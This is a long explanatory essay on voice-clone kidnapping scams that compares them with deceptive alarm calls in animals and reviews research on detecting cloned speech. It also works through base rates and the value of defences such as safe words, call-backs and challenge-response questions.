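If checking costs the parent $50, it is the best choice whenever the probability that the call is real, r, is between 0.01 percent and 99 percent. At r = 1 percent, the parent gains an average of $50 by paying at once and $4,950 by checking first. The parent therefore no longer needs a good estimate of r.

The result changes if delay is dangerous. Let D be the extra harm that the delay does if the kidnapping is real, and ignore the small cost of the call itself. Paying at once is then better when

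rD > (1 − r)L

At r = 1 percent, skipping the check makes sense only if D is above $495,000, which is nearly all the benefit of paying. But a parent who thinks there is an even chance that the call is real should skip the check if the delay would do more than $5,000 of harm, only 1 percent of the benefit. A fraudster can therefore use a convincing voice and a short deadline to make checking look like a bad idea, and the two work better together than alone. *Optimal sampling and signal detection* (Abbott and Sherratt, 2013) extends signal detection theory to cover this kind of choice between speed and accuracy.

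Real checks are also imperfect. If the daughter answers 60 percent of calls when she is safe and none if somebody has kidnapped her, an unanswered call multiplies the odds of a kidnapping by 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). That raises a 1 percent chance to about 2.5 percent. Her parents should not treat the unanswered call as confirmation, and should try her workplace or a friend.

The check also has to be outside the fraudster's control. Arshad adds that the Hong Kong employee in the faked video conference case suspected phishing at first, but dropped his doubts because the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues. He looked for a second source of evidence, but the fraudsters had supplied that too.

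### Monkeys that look but stay put

Tufted capuchins in Argentina's Iguazú National Park do something close to checking alarm calls that may be false. When a dominant monkey is guarding food, lower-ranking ones sometimes give the "hiccup" call that normally warns of cats and snakes. If the others flee into the trees, the caller can take the food. Using bananas on wooden platforms hung from branches, Brandon Wheeler found that monkeys ran away less often when they heard the call near contested food than when they heard it elsewhere, but looked around for danger about as often in both cases.

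Looking around takes little energy and helps a monkey if there is a predator. It gives a deceiver nothing, since the listener keeps its place at the food. Running away could also save the listener's life, but it leaves the food to the deceiver if the call is false.

*Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) tested whether the monkeys could hear that a call was false. It compared alarms given near the platforms with alarms given mostly at dummy ocelots and snakes or recordings of a puma, and found very little difference in sound. Away from contested food, the monkeys reacted to playbacks of false alarms as often as to playbacks of real ones. They therefore seem to judge an alarm by the situation, and to discount it when the caller might gain from it.

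Wheeler and Hammerschmidt acknowledge that the capuchins may instead ignore all kinds of calls while competing for food, rather than countering deception in particular. Not all monkeys behave this way. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found that this species responded most often when competition for food was high, and did not find enough evidence of a defence against deception.

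A parent could follow the capuchins' example by being most suspicious when a call ends in a request for money. This would catch many frauds, but a daughter who is really stranded may ask for money too, so the request is a reason to check the call and doesn't prove it is fake.

### Trusting only some callers

Siberian jays judge an alarm by who gives it. They live in small groups on territories where they hide food for the winter, and neighbouring jays try to steal it. Intruders sometimes give the call for a perched hawk when there is no hawk. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) tested how breeding birds in northern Sweden respond to this call from different individuals.

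The researchers first recorded the calls of breeding jays that had seen a stuffed sparrowhawk. Then they waited until a jay was alone at a feeder with pig fat and played a recording from a loudspeaker three or four metres away. In one experiment, 12 jays each heard a former group member they had last lived with two to five years earlier and a stranger from at least six kilometres away. In another, the calls and the listeners came from 28 pairs of neighbours.

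| Caller | Average time before leaving the feeder | Average time before returning |
|---|---|---|
| Former group member | 0.3 seconds | 437 seconds |
| Stranger (first experiment) | 9.2 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Neighbour | 20.1 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Stranger (second experiment) | 15.2 seconds | 132 seconds |
| No call | 45.1 seconds | 68 seconds |

Jays know their neighbours well and meet them about once a day, so familiarity alone can't explain why they trust a caller. Members of the same group depend on the same territory and have little reason to deceive one another, whereas neighbours compete for food. Cunha and Griesser conclude that jays trust only those they have cooperated with. The first experiment had just 12 birds, but the difference was large and consistent enough to be convincing.

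Jays that heard a neighbour's or stranger's call still left sooner than jays that heard no call. This comparison is less secure because the researchers measured the jays that heard no call in a different year. They observed a false call about every fifth day but a perched hawk only about once in eight and a half months, or roughly 50 false calls to one hawk. If neighbours called at every hawk, about 2 percent of their calls would be real. Cunha and Griesser think this explains why jays don't flee from a neighbour's call. By the response rule, though, a 2 percent chance is too low only if the benefit of fleeing from a real hawk is less than about 50 times the loss from leaving the food, and nobody has measured either. The jays' behaviour may also depend on who else is there. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with young birds all left at once when they heard a stranger's call, perhaps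 because the young have to learn what the call means.

It isn't clear how the jays recognised their old companions. They may have remembered each voice, or noticed that birds that had lived together sound alike. Either way, this defence fails if the mimic can copy the companion's voice. Cunha and Griesser in effect copied it by playing a recording of a former companion through a loudspeaker, and the jays fled in a third of a second, though neither a hawk nor the companion was there. A real neighbour evidently can't imitate a companion well enough, or it would have an easy way to steal fat.

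Like the jays, families must decide whether to act on a call that may be false, and fraudsters can now reproduce a familiar voice as the researchers did. Trusting only close relatives is still sensible, as long as parents don't extend that trust to anyone who merely sounds like one.

### Mimics that fail

After laying her egg, a female cuckoo often gives a bubbling call that resembles a sparrowhawk's. Reed warblers and several other birds, including domestic chickens, respond similarly to both calls. This probably benefits the cuckoo because frightened hosts hide instead of watching the nest.

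Sulej, Charalambidou and Golawski (2025), in *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo*, tested the calls on a former favourite host of the cuckoo. At each of 62 nests in Poland, they played a single recording of a female cuckoo, a sparrowhawk or a harmless dove. The shrikes reacted to 73 percent of cuckoo calls and 52 percent of hawk calls, a difference that could be due to chance. But they tended to approach the loudspeaker after cuckoo calls and hide after hawk calls, and they looked up at the sky only after hawk calls.

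The researchers also tested shrikes on migration in Cyprus, where cuckoos pose no threat because the shrikes aren't nesting. In 122 trials, only hawk calls drew significantly more reactions than dove calls. If the shrikes had mistaken the cuckoo for a hawk, they should have reacted to both. The study used just three recordings of each species, so the result might not hold for every cuckoo, but it is good evidence that some species can hear a difference that others miss. Cuckoos now lay in fewer than 1 percent of nests in most shrike populations. Such resistance may take a long time to evolve, and a person hearing a cloned voice for the first time has had no chance to develop it.

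A receiver can also defeat a mimic without being able to tell it from the animal it imitates. The African cuckoo looks like a hawk, which ought to frighten drongos away from their nests. In *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, drongos responded in the same way to models of both birds, so the resemblance gave the cuckoo no advantage. They may have treated the hawk as a cuckoo and attacked it too. Like the capuchins that looked around and stayed put, the drongos didn't give the mimic the response it wanted. A parent who can't tell a clone from a daughter can likewise respond to every ransom call by contacting the daughter and the police. This helps if the call is real, and a fraudster gets no money if it is fake.

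Why do other receivers stay so easy to fool? Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, offer one answer. In their model, the receiver, the mimic and the genuine sender all spend effort on influencing whether the receiver chooses correctly. When all three do so, the chance of a correct choice settles at

S ÷ (S + M)

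where S is what the genuine sender gains from a correct choice and M is what the mimic gains from a wrong one. If the mimic has four times as much at stake, the receiver is right only one time in five. Surprisingly, the receiver's own stake makes no difference. A receiver with more to lose tries harder, but the genuine sender then tries less by an amount that exactly cancels it out.

This holds only if one party's effort can replace the other's, which seems doubtful for a family. The daughter in a fake kidnapping doesn't know that the call is happening, so she can't adjust her effort to her mother's. She has to do anything that would help her mother recognise her before the call.

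### Five hours in Martinez

In these studies, receivers are most vulnerable when ignoring a real alarm could be fatal, when they have little time, when they have no second source of information and when the mimic can vary its signal. The call to Del Mastro partly met each of these conditions.

Del Mastro's case most resembles the babblers' in the harm that could come from ignoring the call. The man threatened her daughter's life, and the response rule applies to her decision just as it does to a babbler's. But babblers can learn how likely an alarm is to be real, because they hear both true and false ones. Few parents have ever had a real ransom call, so they can't judge from experience how rare one is. Fear may also have made Del Mastro a worse judge of the voice, somewhat as the parasites seem to make paper wasps worse judges, but this is only an analogy, and nobody tested her hearing that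 day.

The comparison with the drongo's changing calls is weaker still. The man played the crying, cut it off, gave orders himself and later promised to release the daughter at a grocery store. He was following a script with several parts, but Arshad's account doesn't mention him changing it after a failed attempt. Cutting off the crying helped him in a simpler way, by leaving Del Mastro only a few words to judge and no chance to ask a question that her daughter could have answered.

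A babbler that stops to check a call may be dead in seconds, so it has to act first. But Del Mastro spent five hours obeying the man and wiring money from several places, which gave her ample time to check with a phone call. He had faked the deadline as well as the voice. He told her, "Do this now, it has to happen now", which made any delay seem dangerous.

He also cut her off from other people, asking whether anyone was with her and telling her not to speak. This left her somewhat like a babbler in a small group, which has to rely on the drongo because it has too few lookouts. But unlike the babbler, Del Mastro had another source of information, her daughter's phone number. When she found nobody at the grocery store, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

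## How well people and machines recognise cloned speech

Del Mastro heard a few tearful words and had to decide whether the voice was her daughter's, whether it came from a person or a machine, and whether to do what the man told her. Researchers usually test one of these judgements at a time, but people often quote the results as if they covered all three, even though someone who suspects that a machine is speaking may still pay.

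### Same person or not

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips with different words to 304 listeners, who said whether both clips came from the same person. They did not tell the listeners that some voices might be synthetic. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question, using the voices of 100 public figures and a different cloning system. They collected 124,876 judgements, though many concerned blends of two voices.

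| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar speakers | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's clones did worse, at 59 percent, but so did their genuine pairs, at 69 percent. Tang and Groh paired clips from separate interviews and podcasts, so the microphone and the speaker's mood could differ. They made each clone from the second recording, so it copied how the speaker sounded that day. The clones' score is therefore best compared with the score for genuine pairs.

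In both studies, a match is only about 1.2 times as likely when the voice is the genuine speaker's as when it is a clone (100 ÷ 83 and 69 ÷ 59), as in the petrol call. But most of these listeners were comparing strangers' voices. In 78 percent of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not identify the first speaker from a choice of four names.

Speaker-recognition software accepts clones more readily than people do. Tang and Groh counted a program as correct when it treated a clone as its source, and the four best programs they tested had error rates of 3 to 5 percent on the pairs that included clones. Tang and Groh suggest training such software on listeners' judgements, so that a bank could flag clones that people would reject. But their listeners also rejected 31 percent of the genuine pairs, so a program that closely copied those judgements would turn away many customers.

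### Human or machine

Barrington and colleagues gave the second task to another 300 listeners, who heard single clips, half of them cloned. They recognised 60.8 percent of the clones as AI and 67.4 percent of the real voices as real, where guessing would give 50 percent. Clones therefore passed as human about 39 percent of the time, much less often than they passed as the right person. A victim may do worse than these listeners, who knew that some clips were fake and could give them their full attention.

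Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025) tested whether synthetic voices now sound more human than real ones, since people sometimes judge synthetic faces to be real more often than photographs of real faces. They cloned 40 real voices, each from about four minutes of speech, and generated another 40 synthetic voices that imitated no particular person. Each of their three experiments had 50 listeners living in Britain.

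| Voices in the experiment | Real voices called human | Clones called human | Generic AI voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | not included | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | not included |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could barely tell the clones from the real voices, though the clones did not sound more human. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned clips. This kept the comparison fair but may have removed sounds that help people recognise a real speaker. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the six clips that every listener judged correctly were all real and contained noises such as mouth clicks and "um". But the amount of background noise did not predict how well listeners did overall, and a phone call can be noisy for many reasons.

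Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for sentences read aloud and 77 percent for spontaneous answers. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This is sensible, but it may not help much against voice conversion, where a real person supplies the natural hesitations.

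People on the phone rarely give the sound of a voice their full attention. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) had 30 participants judge real and cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, comparing each item with the one before. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting clones. In a second experiment, watching related news footage made them better at it. The study was small and the distraction mild, so it is weak evidence of how well people detect clones under severe stress, such as a mother who believes that a cartel has her daughter.

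*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on the opening lines of scam calls about bank fraud, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Participants heard 16 clips, half of them AI, and were right 37.5 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

The study used only two human and two AI voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four. The researchers also wrote "uh" and "um" into the scripts, and a person reading these aloud may sound unusually artificial. The AI voices were stock voices rather than clones, and the clips ended before the caller asked for anything. The study gives some reason to doubt that people can spot AI in scam calls, but it did not test impersonation or whether anyone would have done what the caller asked.

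### More doubt about real voices

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested listeners with an online game. A player hears one clip, can replay it, and labels it real or fake. The game then shows the correct label and the one an automatic detector gave. In 2026 the game collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players, on real speech and on fakes from 138 systems. Müller had run the same game in 2021 with 472 players and fakes from 13 older systems.

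| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that players recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips that players recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy of the automatic detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more sceptical of all recordings. Greater scepticism alone can't explain these figures, because the 2026 players should then have caught more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer.

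Signal detection theory can separate players' threshold for calling a clip fake from their ability to tell real clips from fake ones. If scores for real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width, like the mother's scores for voices, the two averages are 1.21 standard deviations apart in the 2021 figures and 0.92 apart in the 2026 figures. At the 2021 distance, players strict enough to reject 36 percent of real clips would have caught 80 percent of the fakes. Players who still rejected real clips at the 2021 rate would have caught only 62 percent of the new fakes.

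On this reading, the fakes became harder to recognise and the players became stricter. The two changes nearly cancelled out for fakes, so accuracy on them hardly changed, but players mistook real speakers for fakes more often.

This calculation assumes that the real clips were equally easy to recognise in both years. But some of the clips must have been different, because one of the three collections used in 2026 was not available until 2022. If the newer recordings are noisier or more compressed, players in 2021 might have doubted them too. The best test would be to play the 2021 clips to new listeners.

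The fakes changed as well. Players recognised 75.4 percent of the clips from one older family of systems but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services. The game also plays hard fakes more often, so a system that players catch 60 percent of the time appears about four times as often as one they catch 90 percent of the time. The 2021 game used the same rule, but the newer game has 138 systems and therefore more hard ones to choose from.

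Lavan and colleagues' experiments suggest that better fakes could have made players doubt real voices within the game itself. Listeners called the same 40 real recordings human 81 percent of the time when the other voices were generic AI, but only 62 percent of the time when the others were clones. The researchers ran both experiments on the same day, so a change in public attitudes can't explain the drop, which is more than twice the fall that Müller and Choong found over several years.

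Players might also learn to be suspicious because the game shows them the right answer after every clip. Müller and Choong designed it so that half the clips would be real, but the overall accuracy of 68.7 percent is closer to the accuracy on fakes than an even split would produce. If that figure is an average over all judgements, about 65 percent of the clips were fake, and players would have been right to become more suspicious. Müller and Choong may have calculated the average differently, though. They have released the data, so anyone can check the mix and see whether players already doubted real speech in the first round, before getting any feedback.

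The players also chose to take part, and people who look for a deepfake game in 2026 may be more suspicious than those who did so in 2021, or than the public in either year. Players lost nothing by rejecting a real clip, but a parent who rejects a real call for help could lose a child. A person who was as suspicious on the phone as the players were in the game would disbelieve more than a third of genuine callers.

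The study is good evidence that players of this game now reject more of the real speech they hear, and better fakes are a likely cause. But it is only weak evidence that people have become equally suspicious of calls from their relatives.

Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67.0 percent in a player's first five rounds to 71.0 percent among those who had played more than 15, with no further gain after about 20. Some of this gain may be because better players kept going, since only 136 people were still playing by round 50. Players who rated themselves as computer experts did about four percentage points better than the rest. Age and native language made little difference.

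### Voices that listeners know

These experiments mostly used strangers' voices, whereas a mother who hears a clone of her daughter's voice has known the real one for decades. Lavan and colleagues think a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. The evidence on this is limited and mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from a 2021 survey of 200 people by Wenger and colleagues, in which participants could tell artificial from real voices about 80 percent of the time when they knew the voice and about 50 percent when they did not. Cloning has improved a good deal since then. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), which cites that survey, found no significant benefit from knowing the voice. Its 28 Spanish listeners judged real and cloned clips of Spanish celebrities and were right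 76.7 percent of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9 percent when they did not. A study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, and results for celebrities' voices may not apply to the voices of close relatives.

Another experiment used a university professor whose voice the participants knew. Gohsen and colleagues report that participants correctly recognised the clone 37 percent of the time. They could choose among five answers, including "no idea", so this is not necessarily worse than guessing.

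Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, cloned the voices of pairs of friends or other people who knew each other, and 47 participants rated clones and recordings of themselves and their partner. They rated the clones as less trustworthy and competent than the recordings, or at best about equal. Another 47 people who did not know the speakers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. Familiar listeners were evidently sensitive to something that strangers missed or even liked. But the experiment measured impressions, so it does not show how many listeners would have noticed a clone on the phone.

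In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), listeners often recognised the person behind a cloned voice, which made them compare it with the voice they remembered. This suggests that familiarity might both help a clone bring the right person to mind and make listeners more likely to notice its flaws, though only after they have recognised the person.

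None of these experiments tested whether parents can recognise a clone of their own child's voice in an unexpected phone call. Families need this evidence most, but nobody seems to have published it. Parents may well do better than the listeners in these studies, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

### From recognising to obeying

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to a real family scam. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and cloned the voice of one member of each pair. The other member received a scam call in the cloned voice that appeared to come from their relative's or friend's number. The researchers report that the voice and number together were highly persuasive. But seven pairs are too few to estimate how often people would comply, and the trusted number may have persuaded them as much as the voice did.

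Tu and colleagues, cited by Bhatti and colleagues, found that people often go along with scam calls even while saying they are suspicious. A person who would label a recording "fake" in an experiment might therefore still send money.

In an investment game, a player decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who may or may not give some back. *Digital Lyrebirds* reports that players trusted an AI partner significantly more when it spoke to them in a clone of their own voice. The researchers attribute this at least partly to players feeling that the partner was similar to them. The effect was stronger when the audio was clearer.

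Telling players that their partner was an AI did not detectably weaken the effect. This suggests that a voice can influence people who know it is synthetic, though it doesn't prove that disclosure is useless. The result has limited relevance to fraud, since few fraudsters would call someone using a clone of that person's own voice. Relatives sometimes sound alike, so a clone of a daughter's voice might have the same effect on her mother, but the experiments did not test this.

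### How automatic detectors work

Software that detects synthetic speech looks for traces of how a machine produced the sound. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) attributes such traces to systems that learn to minimise their average error, which tend to sound more like an average speaker and lose some of what makes a voice individual. The systems may also pronounce rare words in a slightly different accent, or miss habits such as drawing out the end of a phrase.

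The detector in Müller and Choong's game learns these traces from examples, so programmers don't have to list them. A network called Wav2Vec 2.0, which has learned general patterns of speech from large numbers of recordings, first converts a clip into numbers. A second network, AASIST, then searches those numbers for telltale patterns across time and frequency. It learns the patterns from recordings labelled as real or fake, and uses them to classify new clips.

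The detector was right 94.5 percent of the time on average in 2026, far more often than the players. Its accuracy was over 99 percent on four of the ten families of systems, but only 83.7 percent on autoregressive systems and 84.7 percent on diffusion systems. Autoregressive systems predict each piece of speech from the pieces before it, while diffusion systems start with random noise and gradually turn it into speech. Autoregressive systems are also among the hardest for people to recognise, and they dominate the freely available software.

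Even these figures may overstate the detector's accuracy. Müller and Choong were testing their own detector, and Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. The detector was trained partly on public recordings, and most of the fakes in the game come from public collections, so its training may have included speech from some of the same voice-generation systems. A fraudster can use a system released after the detector was trained. Müller and Choong acknowledge, citing a 2022 study, that detectors do poorly on systems missing from their training, but they don't measure how much accuracy theirs would lose.

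The study gives no separate accuracy for phone calls either. An ordinary phone line removes the highest frequencies and compresses the rest, which can erase some of the traces a detector needs and add distortions. So 94.5 percent is best treated as the accuracy a good detector can reach on web recordings, and it is probably optimistic for a new clone on a bad line.

People and detectors can make different mistakes. In a comparison by Warren and colleagues, described by Sun and colleagues, people recognised real speech more often than several detectors did and caught some robotic-sounding fakes that the detectors missed. Müller and Choong suggest passing uncertain clips to human reviewers. This could work for a newsroom with a day to check a recording, but not for a parent in the middle of a call. Barrington and colleagues note that most detection methods work on finished recordings, and that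 monitoring live calls would raise serious privacy concerns.

### What an alarm means when fakes are rare

Suppose that a phone company solved these problems and ran a detector on every call. Let b be the share of calls that use a clone, s the chance that the detector flags a clone, and f the chance that it flags a genuine call by mistake. The probability that a flagged call really is a clone is

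P(clone, if flagged) = b·s ÷ (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

If the detector is 94.5 percent accurate on both clones and genuine calls, s is 0.945 and f is 0.055. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 calls. The shares of clones are invented.

| Share of calls that use a clone | Clones flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Chance that a flagged call is a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,250 | 2,750 | 94.5% |
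| 1 in 100 | 945 | 5,445 | 14.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 95 | about 5,495 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9 | about 5,499 | 0.2% |

Fakes are common in the game, as in the first row. Ordinary phone calls are probably much closer to the last two rows. If one call in 1,000 used a clone, about 58 of every 59 alarms would be false, and most people would soon learn to ignore them. For even half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one genuine call in 1,000 while still catching 94.5 percent of the clones. Barrington and colleagues likewise say that such technology would need exceedingly high accuracy.

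A phone company could make the same detector's alarms more reliable by using it only on calls that already look suspicious, such as those from an unknown number that lead to a request for money. If one in ten of these calls used a cloned voice, about 66 percent of alarms would be correct. An alarm would then justify ringing the relative the caller claims to be, but not accusing the caller.

Ransom calls carry the opposite danger, that a parent will trust the detector when it raises no alarm. In the earlier example, there were 1,000 fake kidnapping calls for every real one. If all the fake calls use clones and the detector classifies the voice as genuine, the odds that the kidnapping is fake fall from 1,000:1 to about 58:1, which is still a probability of about 98 percent.

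## Shared secrets, test questions and call-backs

A mother who asks a caller for a shared secret, such as a word that only she and her daughter know, doesn't have to judge the voice. A fraudster who doesn't know the word fails the test, however good his voice clone is.

An identity signature is on display whenever the daughter speaks, but a secret protects her only until an outsider observes it. The secret can be a word anybody could say, such as "marmalade", because the difficulty is knowing which word to say. If a family picks its word at random from 2,000 common ones, a stranger with one guess has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting it right, but he is certain to get it right once he has overheard it. The daughter has to say the word to prove that she knows it, so every use risks exposing it.

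### The fairy-wren's password

The superb fairy-wren raises its chicks in a dark, domed nest, where Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays eggs that closely resemble the wren's. The cuckoo chick tends to hatch first and throws its foster siblings out. Yong (2012), in *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, describes how Diane Colombelli-Négrel and her colleagues discovered the wrens' defence. They recorded continuously in 15 nests and found that mothers sing to their eggs. Each mother gave a two-second trill of 19 elements roughly every four minutes, from the ninth day of incubation until the eggs hatched about a week later. Her chicks then begged for food with a call that included one note from the trill, and this note varied a great deal between broods. Mothers also used the note when begging their mates for food, which seems to be how the fathers learned it.

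To test whether the chicks inherited the note, the researchers swapped eggs between nests. The swapped chicks' calls matched those of their foster mothers rather than their biological mothers. The team also played begging calls to adult wrens, which responded more to calls from their own nest than to those of other wren chicks or cuckoos. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* (Kleindorfer, Evans and colleagues, 2013) summarises the conclusion that parents decide whether to feed or abandon a brood based on whether they hear the learned note.

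A cuckoo in the egg hears the same song as the wren embryos but has less time to learn from it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link* puts the learning time at five days for the wrens and two for the cuckoo. Yong attributes the difference to cuckoos laying late, when the wren's clutch is about 12 days old. That can't be right as it stands, because an egg laid then would hatch well after the wrens, and cuckoos usually hatch first. A shorter development time in the egg would better explain the cuckoo's two days.

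The note is therefore only partly secret. The mother repeats it about 15 times an hour to whatever is in her nest, and relies on the cuckoo being unable to learn it in time. Her chicks then reveal it every time they beg. The note is also the same each time, so a recording of it works, as it did in the playback experiment, where the parents responded to a loudspeaker.

### Doubts about the wrens

Later work supports parts of this account. Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures*, recorded 125 females of eight related species and found that all eight use a note in the nest that resembles their chicks' begging. They also found that the heart rates of superb fairy-wren embryos responded more strongly to this note than to the notes that introduce it. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *Prenatal auditory learning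 in avian vocal learners and non-learners*, found that embryos of five species responded less and less to a repeated set of calls. The five included little penguins and Japanese quail, which biologists don't usually think can learn new calls. So embryos can evidently hear calls and get used to them, but this doesn't show that they can reproduce the calls later.

Much of this evidence comes from the same research group. In the egg swaps, the foster mother also looked after the chicks once they had hatched, so they may have learned some of the note then. Rearing does affect begging in other birds. Villain, Boucaud and colleagues (2015), in *Parental influence on begging call structure in zebra finches*, gave 52 zebra finch chicks to foster parents of their own species or another one, and the two groups' calls developed differently. Wren chicks matched their mother more closely if she had sung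 more often during incubation, which supports learning in the egg, but such a mother may also behave differently after hatching.

The defence also often fails. In 2003, Naomi Langmore found that fairy-wrens abandoned only 40 percent of nests that held just a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. The fairy-wrens may not have relied on the note in all of those cases, because a cuckoo that has thrown out the other chicks is alone, and Kleindorfer and colleagues mention that some hosts abandon single chicks.

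Wrens can also try to stop the cuckoo from laying. In 173 playbacks on Kangaroo Island, they gave more alarm calls and came closer to the loudspeaker when they heard cuckoo songs than when they heard a harmless thornbill. They reacted most to Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, their greatest threat. A family that lets unknown numbers go to voicemail does something similar, and relies on its password less often.

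### A chick that can guess again

Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks can also get fed by adjusting their begging to match their host. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) reviews experiments in which chicks moved to thornbill nests did this, even though there were no thornbill chicks left to copy. SciTechDaily describes cuckoo chicks trying out different calls, as if guessing the password. The foster parents probably guide them by bringing more food when a call sounds closer to the right one.

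The thornbill result shows why a password is weaker when the receiver rewards near misses, though it concerns the call of a whole species and doesn't prove that a cuckoo can find the note of a particular fairy-wren nest. Suppose a note has five features, each with five possible forms, making 3,125 combinations. If parents feed only a chick with the complete note, a cuckoo may have to try nearly all of them. If they bring a little more food for each correct feature, the cuckoo can work on one feature at a time and needs at most 25 attempts.

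People also help callers who come close to the right answer. A caller sobs "Mum?", the mother answers "Emma, is that you?", and the caller now knows the daughter's name. A parent who asks for the family's secret word should therefore give no hints and allow no second guess.

### Fresh questions

A fixed word has the same weakness as the wren's note, because anyone who hears it once can repeat it. A challenge-and-response system reduces this risk by letting the receiver choose which question the sender has to answer. If a family has agreed on answers to 20 questions and a fraudster has overheard one of them, he has a 1 in 20 chance of knowing the answer to a question picked at random. But the family has to remember all 20 answers.

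Computers can do this with one secret and a practically unlimited supply of questions. Let K be a secret key and c a random number that the receiver has just chosen. The sender returns

r = f(K, c)

where f is a function that mixes the two so thoroughly that someone who has seen many past values of c and r can't work out K or answer a new c. The receiver, who also has K, does the same calculation and compares the results. If c has 128 random binary digits, the same question will practically never come up twice, so recordings of old answers are useless.

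A fraudster can get past even a fresh question with a relay attack. While the mother waits on one line, he could ring the daughter on another in a clone of the mother's voice, ask her the mother's question and pass on her reply. He could also ring the daughter a day earlier and say, "What's our word? I need to know it's you." The person who picks up the phone can protect against both tricks by asking first and telling the caller nothing secret until the caller has answered.

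### Five checks compared

Families and companies can choose among several such checks. Each one lowers p, the chance in the cheating condition that an impostor is believed, but they differ in what the impostor and the honest user must do to pass.

| Check | What an impostor must obtain | What it costs the honest user | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family safe word | The word | Agreeing on it and remembering it | Somebody forgets it, reveals it or never asks for it |
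| Personal question | The answer, at once | A few seconds | The answer is online or in stolen messages, or the real person has forgotten it |
| Call-back on a known number | Control of that number or phone | A minute or two | Nobody answers, or the receiver rings a number the caller supplied |
| Second approver for payments | The trust of two people | Staff time and delay | The second person relies on the first, or the fraudsters deceive both |
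| Cryptographic key on a device | The unlocked device, or a replacement key | Setting it up, and replacing it after a loss | Account recovery bypasses it, or the owner approves a false request |

Shared secrets and test questions need no special equipment. A call-back needs only a phone, and it works even if the family hasn't agreed on a secret in advance. The number shown on an incoming call can be faked, but a call to a daughter's own number normally reaches her phone. To intercept it, a fraudster has to steal the phone, have its calls forwarded or persuade her phone company to move the number to his SIM card. That takes far more work than cloning her voice, and he has to do it again for each family.

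### Will a frightened parent ask?

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher who studies voice and persuasion, recommended a code word when Arshad asked her about the fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter. In the earlier example, a secret word cut the fraudster's chance of success from 30 percent to 0.1 percent, but only because the parents always asked for it. If they ask in a share a of fake calls and otherwise behave as before, his chance is

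p = (1 − a) · 30% + a · 0.1%

The fraud stops being profitable when its success rate falls to 2.1 percent, so parents would have to ask for the secret word in about 93 percent of calls. If they asked in only half, the scammer would still make about $650 per call. A secret word is worth having for a single family however often other parents ask, but it protects them only if they remember to use it.

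Del Mastro's call shows how a fraudster can keep that share low. The man had cut off the crying, so even if she and her daughter had agreed on a word, she could have asked only him for it. She could still have told him to get the word from her daughter before she paid anything. Negotiators in real kidnappings use questions like this to confirm that the hostage is alive. But a parent has to think of it while a stranger is shouting, and stress tends to make it harder to recall things learned earlier.

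The real daughter may forget the word as well. Let u be the share of genuine callers who can supply it and g the share of fraudsters who can. A correct word has a likelihood ratio of u ÷ g, and a missing word has a ratio of

(1 − u) ÷ (1 − g)

As an invented example, suppose that g, the chance that an impostor gives the right word, is 0.1 percent. A daughter stranded at a petrol station might remember the word nine times in ten. A correct word then multiplies the odds that she is genuine by 900, and a missing one divides them by about ten. A real hostage might give the word only three times in ten, because she is terrified or her captors won't pass on the question. A correct word would still multiply the odds by 300, but a missing one would lower them by only 30 percent. So parents can put great trust in the right word, but in a ransom call its absence is mainly a reason to try the daughter's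 number and contact the police.

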